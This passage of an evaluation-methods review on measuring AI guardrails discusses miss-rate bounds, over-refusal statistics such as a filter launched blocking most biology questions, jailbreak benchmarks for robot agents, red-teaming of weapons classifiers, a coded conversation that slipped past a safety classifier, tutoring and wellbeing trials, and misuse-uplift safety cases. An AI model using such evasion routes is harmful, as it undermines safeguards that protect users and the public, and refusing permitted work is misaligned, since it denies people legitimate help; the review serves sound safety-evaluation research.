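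A tester has to measure a guardrail's miss rate among the conversations that involve risk. In the random sample of 600 Ash conversations, clinicians found that everyone at risk had received crisis resources. With no misses in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% of all conversations, which Stamatis and colleagues report. But only 6 of the 600 involved any risk, so a miss in 0.5% of all conversations would mean missing about half of the risky ones. The 95% interval for the automated grader's detection rate, based on the same six cases, runs from 54% to 100%.

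Measuring the false-alarm rate also takes a large sample. OpenAI's moderation filter wrongly flagged 1 of Verily's 900 harmless messages, or about 0.1%. Because there were so few errors, Nelson and colleagues could say only that 30% to 95% of the filter's alerts would be correct if 0.5% of messages expressed a crisis. To show that the alert's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

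All of this assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester writes 10 messages and rewords each one 30 times, and the detector treats every rewording alike, the 300 cases amount to only 10 tests. If the detector misses none of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. The suicide study that Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed has a similar limit, because its 9,000 chatbot responses cover only 30 questions. *BioFirewall* resamples related cases in whole groups when it calculates its margins of error, which usually makes the margins wider and more realistic.

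Layers of guardrails raise the same issue. Two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous messages would together miss 1% if their failures were independent. Filters that share training data tend to miss the same messages, and in the worst case the pair still misses 10%. Eslamimehr gives a formula for the cases in between. If there is a 5% chance that something disables both filters at once, the pair could miss about 6%, and adding more filters could not guarantee a miss rate below 5%.

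The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. This assumption fails when an opponent adapts, because an attacker looks for cases that the tester left out. Teenagers hiding something from their parents also adapt, though less systematically. Even without adapting, someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a filter that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

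### Certifying a miss rate

Researchers have begun to build the upper limit into the design of the guardrail. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) starts with a general-purpose language model that follows written instructions to allow or block each request. The simpler of its two methods generates 20 versions of the instructions and tests them all on held-back labelled cases. It calculates an upper limit on each version's miss rate, allowing for the chance that one of the 20 does well by luck. It discards every version whose limit exceeds a chosen target, then picks the remaining version that blocks the fewest harmless requests. In 4 of 12 settings, no version met the target, so the method returned nothing. The second method rewrites the instructions as it goes, and found a version that met the target in all 12.

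Every certified guardrail met its target on fresh test data, but the guardrails also blocked harmless cases (over-refusal). On a dataset of attacks hidden in documents, with the second method choosing the instructions, GPT-5.4-mini let through 89% of harmless cases when the target for missed attacks was 30%, and 78% when the target was 10%. The stricter target therefore meant a false-alarm rate of 22%, which may be tolerable for a filter that asks users to try again but would produce about 220,000 wrong alerts a week in the alert example.

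The certificate no longer holds if the mix of attacks, the users or the underlying model changes, and it does not cover attackers who keep trying. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts separately. Two sets of instructions tuned only for average performance ended up missing 80% of attacks, one after 40 attempts per case and the other after 100. The version certified at 10% missed at most 7% even after 100 attempts. This is encouraging, but it was observed for only one kind of attack on one dataset.

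### Missed instructions, actual hazards and cost

A missed case does not always lead to harm, and a few bench tests measure both. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guardrails on a language model that controls a robot in a simulated home. They gave it 300 unsafe instructions, disguised by five kinds of attack, and 300 safe ones. They separately recorded how often the guardrail failed to step in and how often the hazard, such as a fire, occurred in the simulator.

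| Guardrail | Unsafe instructions missed | Hazard happened | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% | – | 65% | 1.0 |
| AgentSpec | 80% | 36% | 3% | 64% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | 7% | 6% | 91% | 11% | 4.45 |

A fourth set of results shows why the two measures should be read together. The guardrail RoboGuard missed 82% of unsafe instructions, but hazards happened in only 24% of cases, half as many as with no guardrail, because RoboGuard can make the robot revise its plan. Estimating real-world risk from these rates requires further assumptions, such as how often people give household robots unsafe instructions.

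RoboSafe has the best safety figures but makes the robot nearly useless. Wang and colleagues rank it last by averaging five measures with equal weight. The operator of a factory with dangerous machinery might weight those measures differently.

Testers can also measure how often a guardrail would flag real traffic before it takes effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers ran the newest version on real conversations without acting on its results. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, against 0.38% for the previous generation, and needed a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design. The 0.05% may include some genuine attempts to get such help, so it is not strictly a false-alarm rate. The company behind the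 parental alert could run the same kind of test for a week and count the alerts it would have sent.

Cunningham and colleagues also report more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which nobody found a single method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. The result depends on who is attacking. An earlier design had passed the same kind of test, but experts outside the programme found such methods using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The comparisons between designs also rest on small counts. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on one of its successors. The successor's rate is about half that of the old system, but with only two findings the difference could be chance.

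A company may choose a high rate of over-refusal on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It later retrained the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85%. The announcement gives no rate of missed dangerous requests before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the retrained filter misses more of them. A high rate of false alarms would be harder to defend for the parental alert, where a false alarm can itself harm the teenager.

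### Test cases that differ from real use

A benchmark can be too easy to separate good systems from bad ones. Stamatis and colleagues ran four published test sets, and almost every model got a near-perfect score on two of them, including one designed to get around safeguards over several turns.

Testing a guardrail on cases from its training data also inflates its score. NVIDIA's filter caught 76% of crises in Verily's messages and 91% in NVIDIA's own dataset, some of which NVIDIA had used to train the filter. Nelson and colleagues warn about this overlap. But the gap was even larger for OpenAI's filter, which caught 42% in Verily's messages and 88% in NVIDIA's, so NVIDIA's messages may have suited general-purpose filters better. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Testers can avoid the overlap by writing new cases for each round and keeping them private.

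Verily's test used only standalone messages, which are a poor substitute for conversations. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* gives the example of a support chatbot that is instructed to recommend professional help but may fail to do so when no single message is alarming.

One Ash user explained a private code, in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close the danger was, and later wrote only in that code. Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag these messages because they no longer mentioned self-harm explicitly, but the conversational model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. A test made of single messages could not have included this case, because the danger was clear only from the earlier part of the conversation. To test the parental alert properly, the company would have to replay whole conversations in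 order and record how early the detector reacts in each one.

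## Randomised trials with users

A randomised trial can measure what parents do with an alert and whether fewer teenagers get hurt. Replaying old conversations can show how early a detector reacts, but it can't show either of these outcomes. In a trial, the company would randomly choose which families get the alert, then count injuries in each group. With enough families, the two groups should be similar in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If injuries then differ by more than chance would explain, the alert is the likely cause.

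Most randomised trials of generative AI compare people who have a chatbot with people who don't, which tests the product as a whole. To test a guardrail, researchers have to give two groups the same product and vary only the guardrail. Few have done so, and the clearest example comes from mathematics lessons.

### A guarded tutor in a Turkish high school

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave AI tutors to nearly 1,000 high school students in about fifty ordinary classrooms in Turkey. They were concerned that students would let the AI do the thinking and learn less. The trial used four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the mathematics course, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*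 in 2025.

One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, with instructions meant to protect learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, GPT Tutor included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as the textbook. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

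| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the plain tutor as a "crutch" during practice and then did worse without it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed that loss.

The practice scores were a badly misleading proxy for exam performance. A school that looked only at them would have judged the plain tutor a success, even though it lowered exam results. The school would have rated GPT Tutor even higher, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised on their own, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out.

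The trial needed all three groups. The guardrail had a large benefit when GPT Tutor was compared with GPT Base. The comparison with no AI tested whether the guarded product was worth having, and GPT Tutor made little difference to exam scores. The guardrail would have looked useless if the trial had left out GPT Base. Without the no-AI group, a school might have concluded that the guarded tutor improves learning, when it mostly avoided a harm that the plain tutor had introduced.

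GPT Tutor combined several protections, so the trial can't show whether the hints, the teachers' input or something else produced the result. The trial covered only one subject, and its four sessions were too few to show whether students would have learned to use the plain tutor more sensibly over a year. The model is also three years old. A trial of 1,000 students was large enough because nearly every student has an exam score, but it would be far too small to study an outcome that affects one teenager in several thousand.

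### Later trials of AI tutors

The harm that GPT Tutor prevented does not appear in every trial. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group was allowed to use any AI tool, with no added guardrail, and the rest could not use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher (0.27 standard deviations), enough to lift an average student above about 61% of a comparable group. About three-quarters of the gain remained a week later.

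These students were older than those in Turkey, and their pay depended on how well they did. Either difference might explain why unguarded AI helped them. Students who asked the AI for explanations kept their gains better than those who had it draft their essays, but they chose how to use it, so this comparison was not randomised.

A guardrail can also lower students' scores. Like Bastani and colleagues, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomised a guardrail in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, a study of 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for good results. Some had only a textbook, some could also use an AI tutor whenever they liked, and some could use the tutor only after reading on their own. Students with unrestricted access outscored those under the reading rule by 0.21 SD, according to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances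 Student Learning*, a summary of the study, even though the rule seems a sensible protection against laziness.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The researchers assigned whole grades either to practise mathematics on the learning site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, or to continue with their usual remedial lessons. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as they seem to rise with Khan Academy alone. Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A rule about how a tutor answers can do little for students who don't ask it anything. No group had an AI tutor that gave answers, so the trial can't show whether withholding them helped.

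A companion trial with more than 6,000 students in the same district better separated the effects of the intervention's parts. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) randomised both AI help and a "mastery" rule on when students could move on. With the rule, more students answered three questions in a row correctly, but the rule alone did not improve their scores on a later test. Combining AI help with the rule produced the most promising later results, though Oreopoulos and colleagues describe these gains as only marginally significant.

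Two university trials reached opposite conclusions. In one, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students, to have an AI tutor on their course website or not. In sections with the tutor, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower and online participation 0.90 lower than in sections of the same course without it. The tutor had a guarded mode that led students towards an answer, but instructors decided whether to switch it on, and only two had it on at the end of term.

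In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) doubts that access to the tutor lowered performance by 0.37 SD, because only about 15% of students with access ever opened it. If the tutor harmed only those students, they would have lost about 2.5 SD on average (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to drop an average student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is hard to believe. The tutor might also have harmed non-users, for instance if instructors taught differently once they had it. But with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders landing in the tutor group could also account for part of the gap.

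Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, let instructors build AI tools for their own classes, which had 7,200 students in total. They randomly assigned each class to get its tools immediately or a term later. Scores on exams without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD. Most instructors had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, much as GPT Tutor did. But Li and colleagues did not randomise that feature, and they say the trial was too small to distinguish the effects of different designs. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish one.

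The tutoring trials don't support a general rule that restricting an AI tutor protects learning. A bundle of restrictions prevented a loss of learning in one school, but a different restriction reduced learning gains in a laboratory.

### Trials on wellbeing

Trials on wellbeing are closer to the parental alert, though none of those below tested one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything the person liked.

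Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and spent less time with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants who talked to the chatbot longest each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

The participants chose how long to talk, and people whose lives were getting lonelier may have talked more for that reason. A company therefore can't conclude from that last finding that a daily time limit would help. To test a limit, researchers would have to assign it to half the participants at random.

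In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested a mild guardrail in a randomised trial. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed their hobbies. Four of the eight groups had a chatbot with a safety prompt, which gave it written instructions based on practice in psychological therapy. The other four had a chatbot with minimal safety instructions.

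Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. They felt no better than the people who had talked about hobbies. Because so many people act on a chatbot's advice, unsafe advice could do real harm.

The safety prompt made no detectable difference to how often the model gave harmful advice. Luettgau and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting has limited effect, but harmful advice was so rare that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Only 22 people would have received any. If 20 of them were in the advice groups and the prompt halved the risk, about 13 would have used the model without the prompt and 7 the model with it. A prompt with no effect would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

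The researchers gave every participant a second guardrail, a filter that checked each reply and had the model rewrite any that looked harmful. They logged the replies it stopped, later reviewed them by hand, and found that 22 people would otherwise have seen potentially harmful advice. This is an easy way to estimate some of what would have happened with no filter, without exposing anyone to those replies. It can't show how many of the 22 would have come to harm, and the count excludes any harmful replies that the filter missed.

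Campellone, Flom and colleagues, in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether guardrails worked during real use of Woebot, a mental health chatbot. They assigned 160 adults to use either a generative version or an older, rule-based version for two weeks. The generative version had extra guardrails, such as instructions not to diagnose and a check for off-topic messages. The team, all from Woebot's maker, then reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found no violations.

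If the 2,207 replies were independent, finding no failures would put the true failure rate below about 0.14%, by the rule of three. But the replies came from at most 81 people, and one person's conversation can go wrong several times. Three of the four replies that the reviewers called undesirable but not violations came from a single session with one user. Counting users instead of replies raises the upper limit to almost 4%. The trial also excluded anyone who had a plan or intention to kill themselves or had attempted suicide in the past year, the people for whom a failure would matter most.

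Sorting the ten trials by what chance decided shows how few of them tested a guardrail.

| Trial | What chance decided | Did it randomise a guardrail? |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain tutor, guarded tutor or no AI | Yes, several together |
| Fischer and colleagues | Open tutor, tutor after reading or no AI | Yes |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Safety prompt or minimal prompt, among other features | Yes for the prompt, no for the filter |
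| Oreopoulos and colleagues | AI help or not, mastery rule or not | Only if the mastery rule counts as one |
| Contractor and Reyes | Any AI or none | No |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Guarded tutor or usual lessons | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Tutor on the course website or not | No |
| Li and colleagues | Instructor's AI tools now or a term later | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | No |
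| Campellone and colleagues | Generative or rules-based chatbot | No |

The three clear cases measured exam scores, wellbeing and the content of replies. None of the ten randomised a guardrail and then counted injuries.

### Guidelines for AI trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Four principles cover construct, internal, external and statistical validity. The fifth covers transparency, repeatability and verification, meaning that outsiders can see what the researchers did, rerun the analysis and repeat the study with new people. The guidelines draw on long experience in medicine, psychology and economics, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI studies. They also address trials that vary access to AI, so some need adapting for a trial of the alert, in which everyone would have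 the chatbot.

The strictest guideline requires a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes, instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the guardrail had no effect. The lower threshold cuts the risk of accepting a guardrail that has no effect from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. The argument is that early studies in a young field set precedents, so early mistakes do a lot of damage. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group.

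The trial by Li and colleagues shows how much depends on that exception. Its p-values were 0.019 and 0.038, which pass the usual threshold but fail the strict one. The trial was preregistered and included 7,200 students, but it randomised 55 classes rather than individual students, and students in the same class share a teacher and an exam. Counted by class, the trial is small, so its result is promising rather than settled.

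The guidelines also list dozens of threats to a trial. Three of them bear on the alert.

- Model updates. In January 2026, during the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that it opened by default. The guidelines advise fixing the model version. A company that can't hold back security fixes for six months could instead give every update to both groups on the same day. The comparison would stay fair, although it would then describe a series of products instead of one.
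- Control groups that get the treatment anyway. Contractor and Reyes had supervisors watching, and almost nobody in their control group used AI. In an ordinary university term, students without an official tutor can still open ChatGPT at home. Parents in the alert's control group could likewise install a monitoring app. This makes a working guardrail look weaker than it is.
- Spillover between groups. A teenager whose parents received an alert may warn friends at school that the chatbot tells on people. If friends in the control group then hide their distress too, injuries could rise equally in both groups, and the trial would report no effect from an alert that was doing harm.

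The usual remedy for spillover is to randomly assign whole schools or towns instead of families, which requires a larger trial. When some people don't follow their assignment, the guidelines recommend an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as they were originally assigned. Companies and regulators need this comparison because it estimates the effect of offering the guardrail to everybody, including those who ignore it or switch it off. As a secondary check, researchers can also estimate the effect on those who used it.

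### How many teenagers a trial would need

Serious harms are rare, so a trial that counts them has to be very large. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

people per group = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people harmed without and with the guardrail. The value of a depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of b depends on the power, the probability that the trial detects a real effect of the expected size, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

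Suppose that 2 in 10,000 teenagers would suffer an injury that needs intensive care, and that the alert halves this to 1 in 10,000. Then (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85, the bracket is about 0.0003, and the squared difference is 0.0001², or 0.00000001, so the trial needs about 235,000 teenagers per group. At the stricter 0.5% level, a rises to 2.81 and the trial needs about 400,000 per group. The trials have to be this large because the injuries are so rare. Even the smaller one would have only about 47 injuries in the group without the alert and 23 or 24 in the group with it.

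The same formula gives very different sizes for other outcomes. All the rates are invented.

| Outcome | Without the alert | With the alert | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal teenager tells an adult | 30% | 33% | 3,800 | 6,400 |
| Injury needing intensive care | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 400,000 |
| Injury needing any medical care | 30 in 10,000 | 27 in 10,000 | 496,000 | 841,000 |

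The bottom row shows the claim the company set out to test. Doing so requires the largest trial, even though the injuries are more common, because the alert prevents only a tenth of them. A company with a million linked accounts would have to enrol nearly all of them. According to the guidelines, it would need roughly four times as many again to learn whether the alert works differently for boys and girls.

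Assigning whole schools multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of teenagers per school and r measures how much more alike teenagers' outcomes are within a school than between schools. With 500 teenagers per school and an r of only 0.001, the multiplier is about 1.5, so the required sample rises from 235,000 per group to about 352,000.

The small trial in the top row is far cheaper because telling an adult is common. But telling an adult is only a proxy, and the Turkish practice scores show how badly a proxy can mislead. A company could still run the small trial first and stop there if the alert made teenagers less likely to tell anyone.

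Researchers would also need fewer participants if they randomised teenagers only when the detector flagged them. Suppose the detector flags 300 of every 10,000 teenagers over six months, 4% of those flagged would injure themselves without an alert, and the alert lowers this to 3%. The trial would then need about 5,300 flagged teenagers per group, or 10,600 in total. Finding them would take roughly 350,000 linked accounts, about a third of what the full trial needs. But every teenager in such a trial knows that an alert may go out, and those who keep quiet for that reason are not flagged, so the comparison leaves them out.

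### The ethics of withholding a guardrail

A parent whose child died in the control group could say that the company knew of the danger and decided at random whether to tell the family. If the company already had good evidence that the alert saves lives, that accusation would be fair and the trial would be wrong.

The usual justification for a medical trial is equipoise, which means that informed people are genuinely uncertain which group will do better. The alert seems to meet that condition, since it could prevent injuries or discourage teenagers from speaking up. Sending it to every family at once would expose them all to that risk and leave no comparison group to reveal any harm. A trial would expose only half of the families and compare their outcomes with those of the other half.

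Equipoise does not hold for every guardrail. It would be wrong to remove a working filter on instructions for suicide methods from half of a company's users for a trial. Luettgau and colleagues had similar reasons for keeping their filter on for everyone, and they note that deliberately varying the severity of people's problems would have been ethically very difficult. The same caution limits trials that measure how much AI improves dangerous skills, such as one that tested novices in a biology laboratory.

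Researchers can design a trial so that the control group gives up less. Its members can still have other protections. In the alert trial, they would still see a crisis helpline, and the chatbot could help them choose an adult to tell. The control group can also get the guardrail later, as the classes in the trial by Li and colleagues did and as the guidelines suggest. When a company starts different groups at different times like this, it is running a staged rollout. Researchers can also limit exposure, as Bastani and colleagues did by confining the plain tutor to four sessions.

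Human reviewers pose a harder problem, because a reviewer who reads a message from a teenager about to attempt suicide has to act, even if the teenager is in the control group. The protocol should require the same emergency response in both groups. That removes the gravest cases from the comparison, so the trial would measure the alert's effect on teenagers in less immediate danger. Protecting participants often means learning least about the people in most danger, as it did when Campellone and colleagues excluded people at high risk.

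The guidelines call for ethics review, clear information about the AI and checks that people have understood it. Both the parent and the teenager would have to consent to a trial of the alert, and families who agree may get on better than those who refuse. Each family should also be told which version it has. A parent who believes that alerts are on may assume that no alert means no problem and watch less closely, which would leave a control family worse off than if the alert had never existed. Randomising only when the detector fires makes this worse, because every parent in the trial would expect an alert that half of them would never get.

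An independent board should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial under rules the researchers set in advance. Without such rules, repeated checking raises the risk of false findings. If the board checks the data five times at the usual 5% threshold, a guardrail with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to help or harm at least once. The board also needs figures from both groups on harms other than injury, such as punishment at home.

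A legal duty to provide a safeguard can rule out trials that withhold it from a control group. If the bill from Senators Husted and Kim made parental alerts compulsory, an American control group without alerts would be illegal unless Congress wrote in an exception. A company could still compare two wordings of the alert or two kinds of advice to parents.

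## Estimating the effect on harms too rare or dangerous to test

A large company could run a trial of the parental alert, though it would need hundreds of thousands of teenagers. But no trial could count the biological attacks a guardrail prevents, because researchers would have to recruit would-be attackers, give half of them an unguarded assistant and count the victims. Comparing the years before and after launch wouldn't work either, because large attacks are so rare. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI, and that the lack of recent biological attacks only sets an upper limit on that risk.

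Aircraft makers have a similar problem. American rules require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. No maker can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate a rate for the whole aircraft. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI propose something similar for AI. An analyst breaks the path from a model's abilities to a harm into steps, estimates each step from whatever evidence exists, and combines the results. Somebody also has to justify treating each measurement as a guide to what real attackers would do.

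### A worked example

Suppose people attempt some kind of attack 100 times a year. Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed, and with an unguarded assistant, 3% do. The guardrail returns half of the users to the 1% success rate, while the other half still get the assistant's full help. These figures are invented.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 × 1% | 1 |
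| Unguarded assistant | 100 × 3% | 3 |
| Guarded assistant | 50 × 1% + 50 × 3% | 2 |

The unguarded assistant adds two successes a year, and the guardrail prevents one of them. The developer could say that the guardrail halves the risk AI adds, and a critic could say that the guarded assistant still doubles the risk that existed before, from one success a year to two. Both would be right, and the product may be too dangerous to release even though its guardrail works.

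Nobody could confirm these figures by counting attacks. If the true average were three a year, about 42% of years would have two or fewer by chance. According to the sample-size formula for trials, with years in place of people, detecting the difference reliably would take about 39 years with the guardrail and 39 without it.

### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could estimate these numbers and defend the result. The safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated level, would serve as the written justification that the last of AISI's five steps requires. The hypothetical developer runs its assistant on its own servers and is concerned about people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" means more than two weeks of work.

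The developer begins by measuring how much effort the safeguards add for a misuser. Specialists write harmful requests that represent the help a misuser would want. A red team then tries to get useful answers from the guarded assistant, and the developer records how much time each tester spends and how many requests succeed. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer). A separate test estimates how much time a misuser would lose to account bans, and the developer adds this to the total.

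The developer then feeds this estimate into an uplift model, which combines it with how long people are willing to keep trying:

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The chance of success rises with the time a person spends, so the risk model averages it over short and long attempts. Experts estimate how many attempts there would be, how long they would last, how much damage a success would do and how often people would succeed without AI. Tests of the AI model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate the success rate with an unguarded assistant. Red-team results show how much the safeguards slow a misuser down. The developer calculates the risk with no assistant, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one. The remaining uplift is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

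For example, suppose that 10 weeks of work with an unguarded assistant gives a 1.5% chance of success and 20 weeks gives 3%. If the safeguards delay everyone by 10 weeks, a person willing to spend 20 weeks now has a 1.5% chance. A person who would give up after 10 weeks gets no help from the assistant. Taken literally, the equations give that person no chance of success, although they would have had some chance without an assistant. A real misuser would turn to other sources, so a modeller should not let the guarded success rate fall below the rate without an assistant. The worked example avoids this problem by having blocked users fall back on the 1% rate.

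The model also assumes that attempts are independent, that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make them all conservative, so that they overstate the risk. The fixed number of attempts needs the most care. SaferAI's companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes three ways AI can help attackers. It can make each attack more likely to succeed, let them launch more attacks, and put larger or better-defended victims within reach. A model that fixes the number of attempts leaves out the second.

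### The claims in the safety case

The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a given class of risk above a set limit. It depends on all the claims below it.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The assistant can push risk past the limit only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' interpretation of tests of dangerous capabilities |
| The tests do not overstate how well the safeguards work | Representative requests, testers more able than real novices, and a model that behaves the same in tests as in use |
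| The uplift model does not understate the risk | Experts' judgement of its assumptions and figures |
| The developer will act before risk passes the limit | Continuous testing, a promise to fix problems within a month, and a simulation of sudden failure |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

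The table makes weaknesses in the case easier to see. In the full version, four of the supporting entries contain only the words "expert assessment". Two of the claims also depend on promises about the developer's future conduct, which no test before launch can verify.

The simulation models what happens if the safeguards suddenly stop working. In the run that Clymer and colleagues describe, risk took three months to pass the limit, because a novice's attempt takes a long time. A developer that can restrict access within one month would therefore be fast enough. In the worked example, which ignores the time an attempt takes, a complete one-month failure would raise the year's expected successes from 2 to about 2.1, and a six-month one would raise them to 2.5.

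This reasoning fails for harms that take only a few days or a handful of requests, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. It also doesn't suit models that anyone can download, since the developer can't withdraw them.

### Measuring uplift without causing harm

The 1% and 3% in the worked example are the easiest parts of the model to study with real people. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The second condition shows whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on the model's answer. The main measure is an uplift ratio:

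uplift ratio = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. They should first show that performance on such a task predicts performance on others like it. The paper also recommends studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would cause concern, because wrongly declaring a model safe is worse than a false alarm.

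A cheaper method is to have people write plans and ask experts to grade them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of this kind run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. The participants had little or no relevant education. Some planned with public tools only, some had the model from the start, and some revised their own earlier plans with its help. The graders did not know who had used the model. The model's instructions sometimes earned expert-level ratings in all four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but the study confirmed a material uplift only in the radiological one. A red team that looked only at the model's answers would have reported the same concern in every domain.

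*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of practical laboratory work, which plans on paper leave out. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without guidance on harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial comes closer to testing an unguarded assistant than a guarded one. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

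Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. But for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and 69% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the other group. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

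*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices without it. A company that used that ratio directly in its misuse model would have assumed that AI helps novices much more than the laboratory trial found.

### What the null result rules out

"No significant difference" does not mean "no effect". For the core tasks, the uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half, but are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. If just two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

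The trial was this imprecise because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

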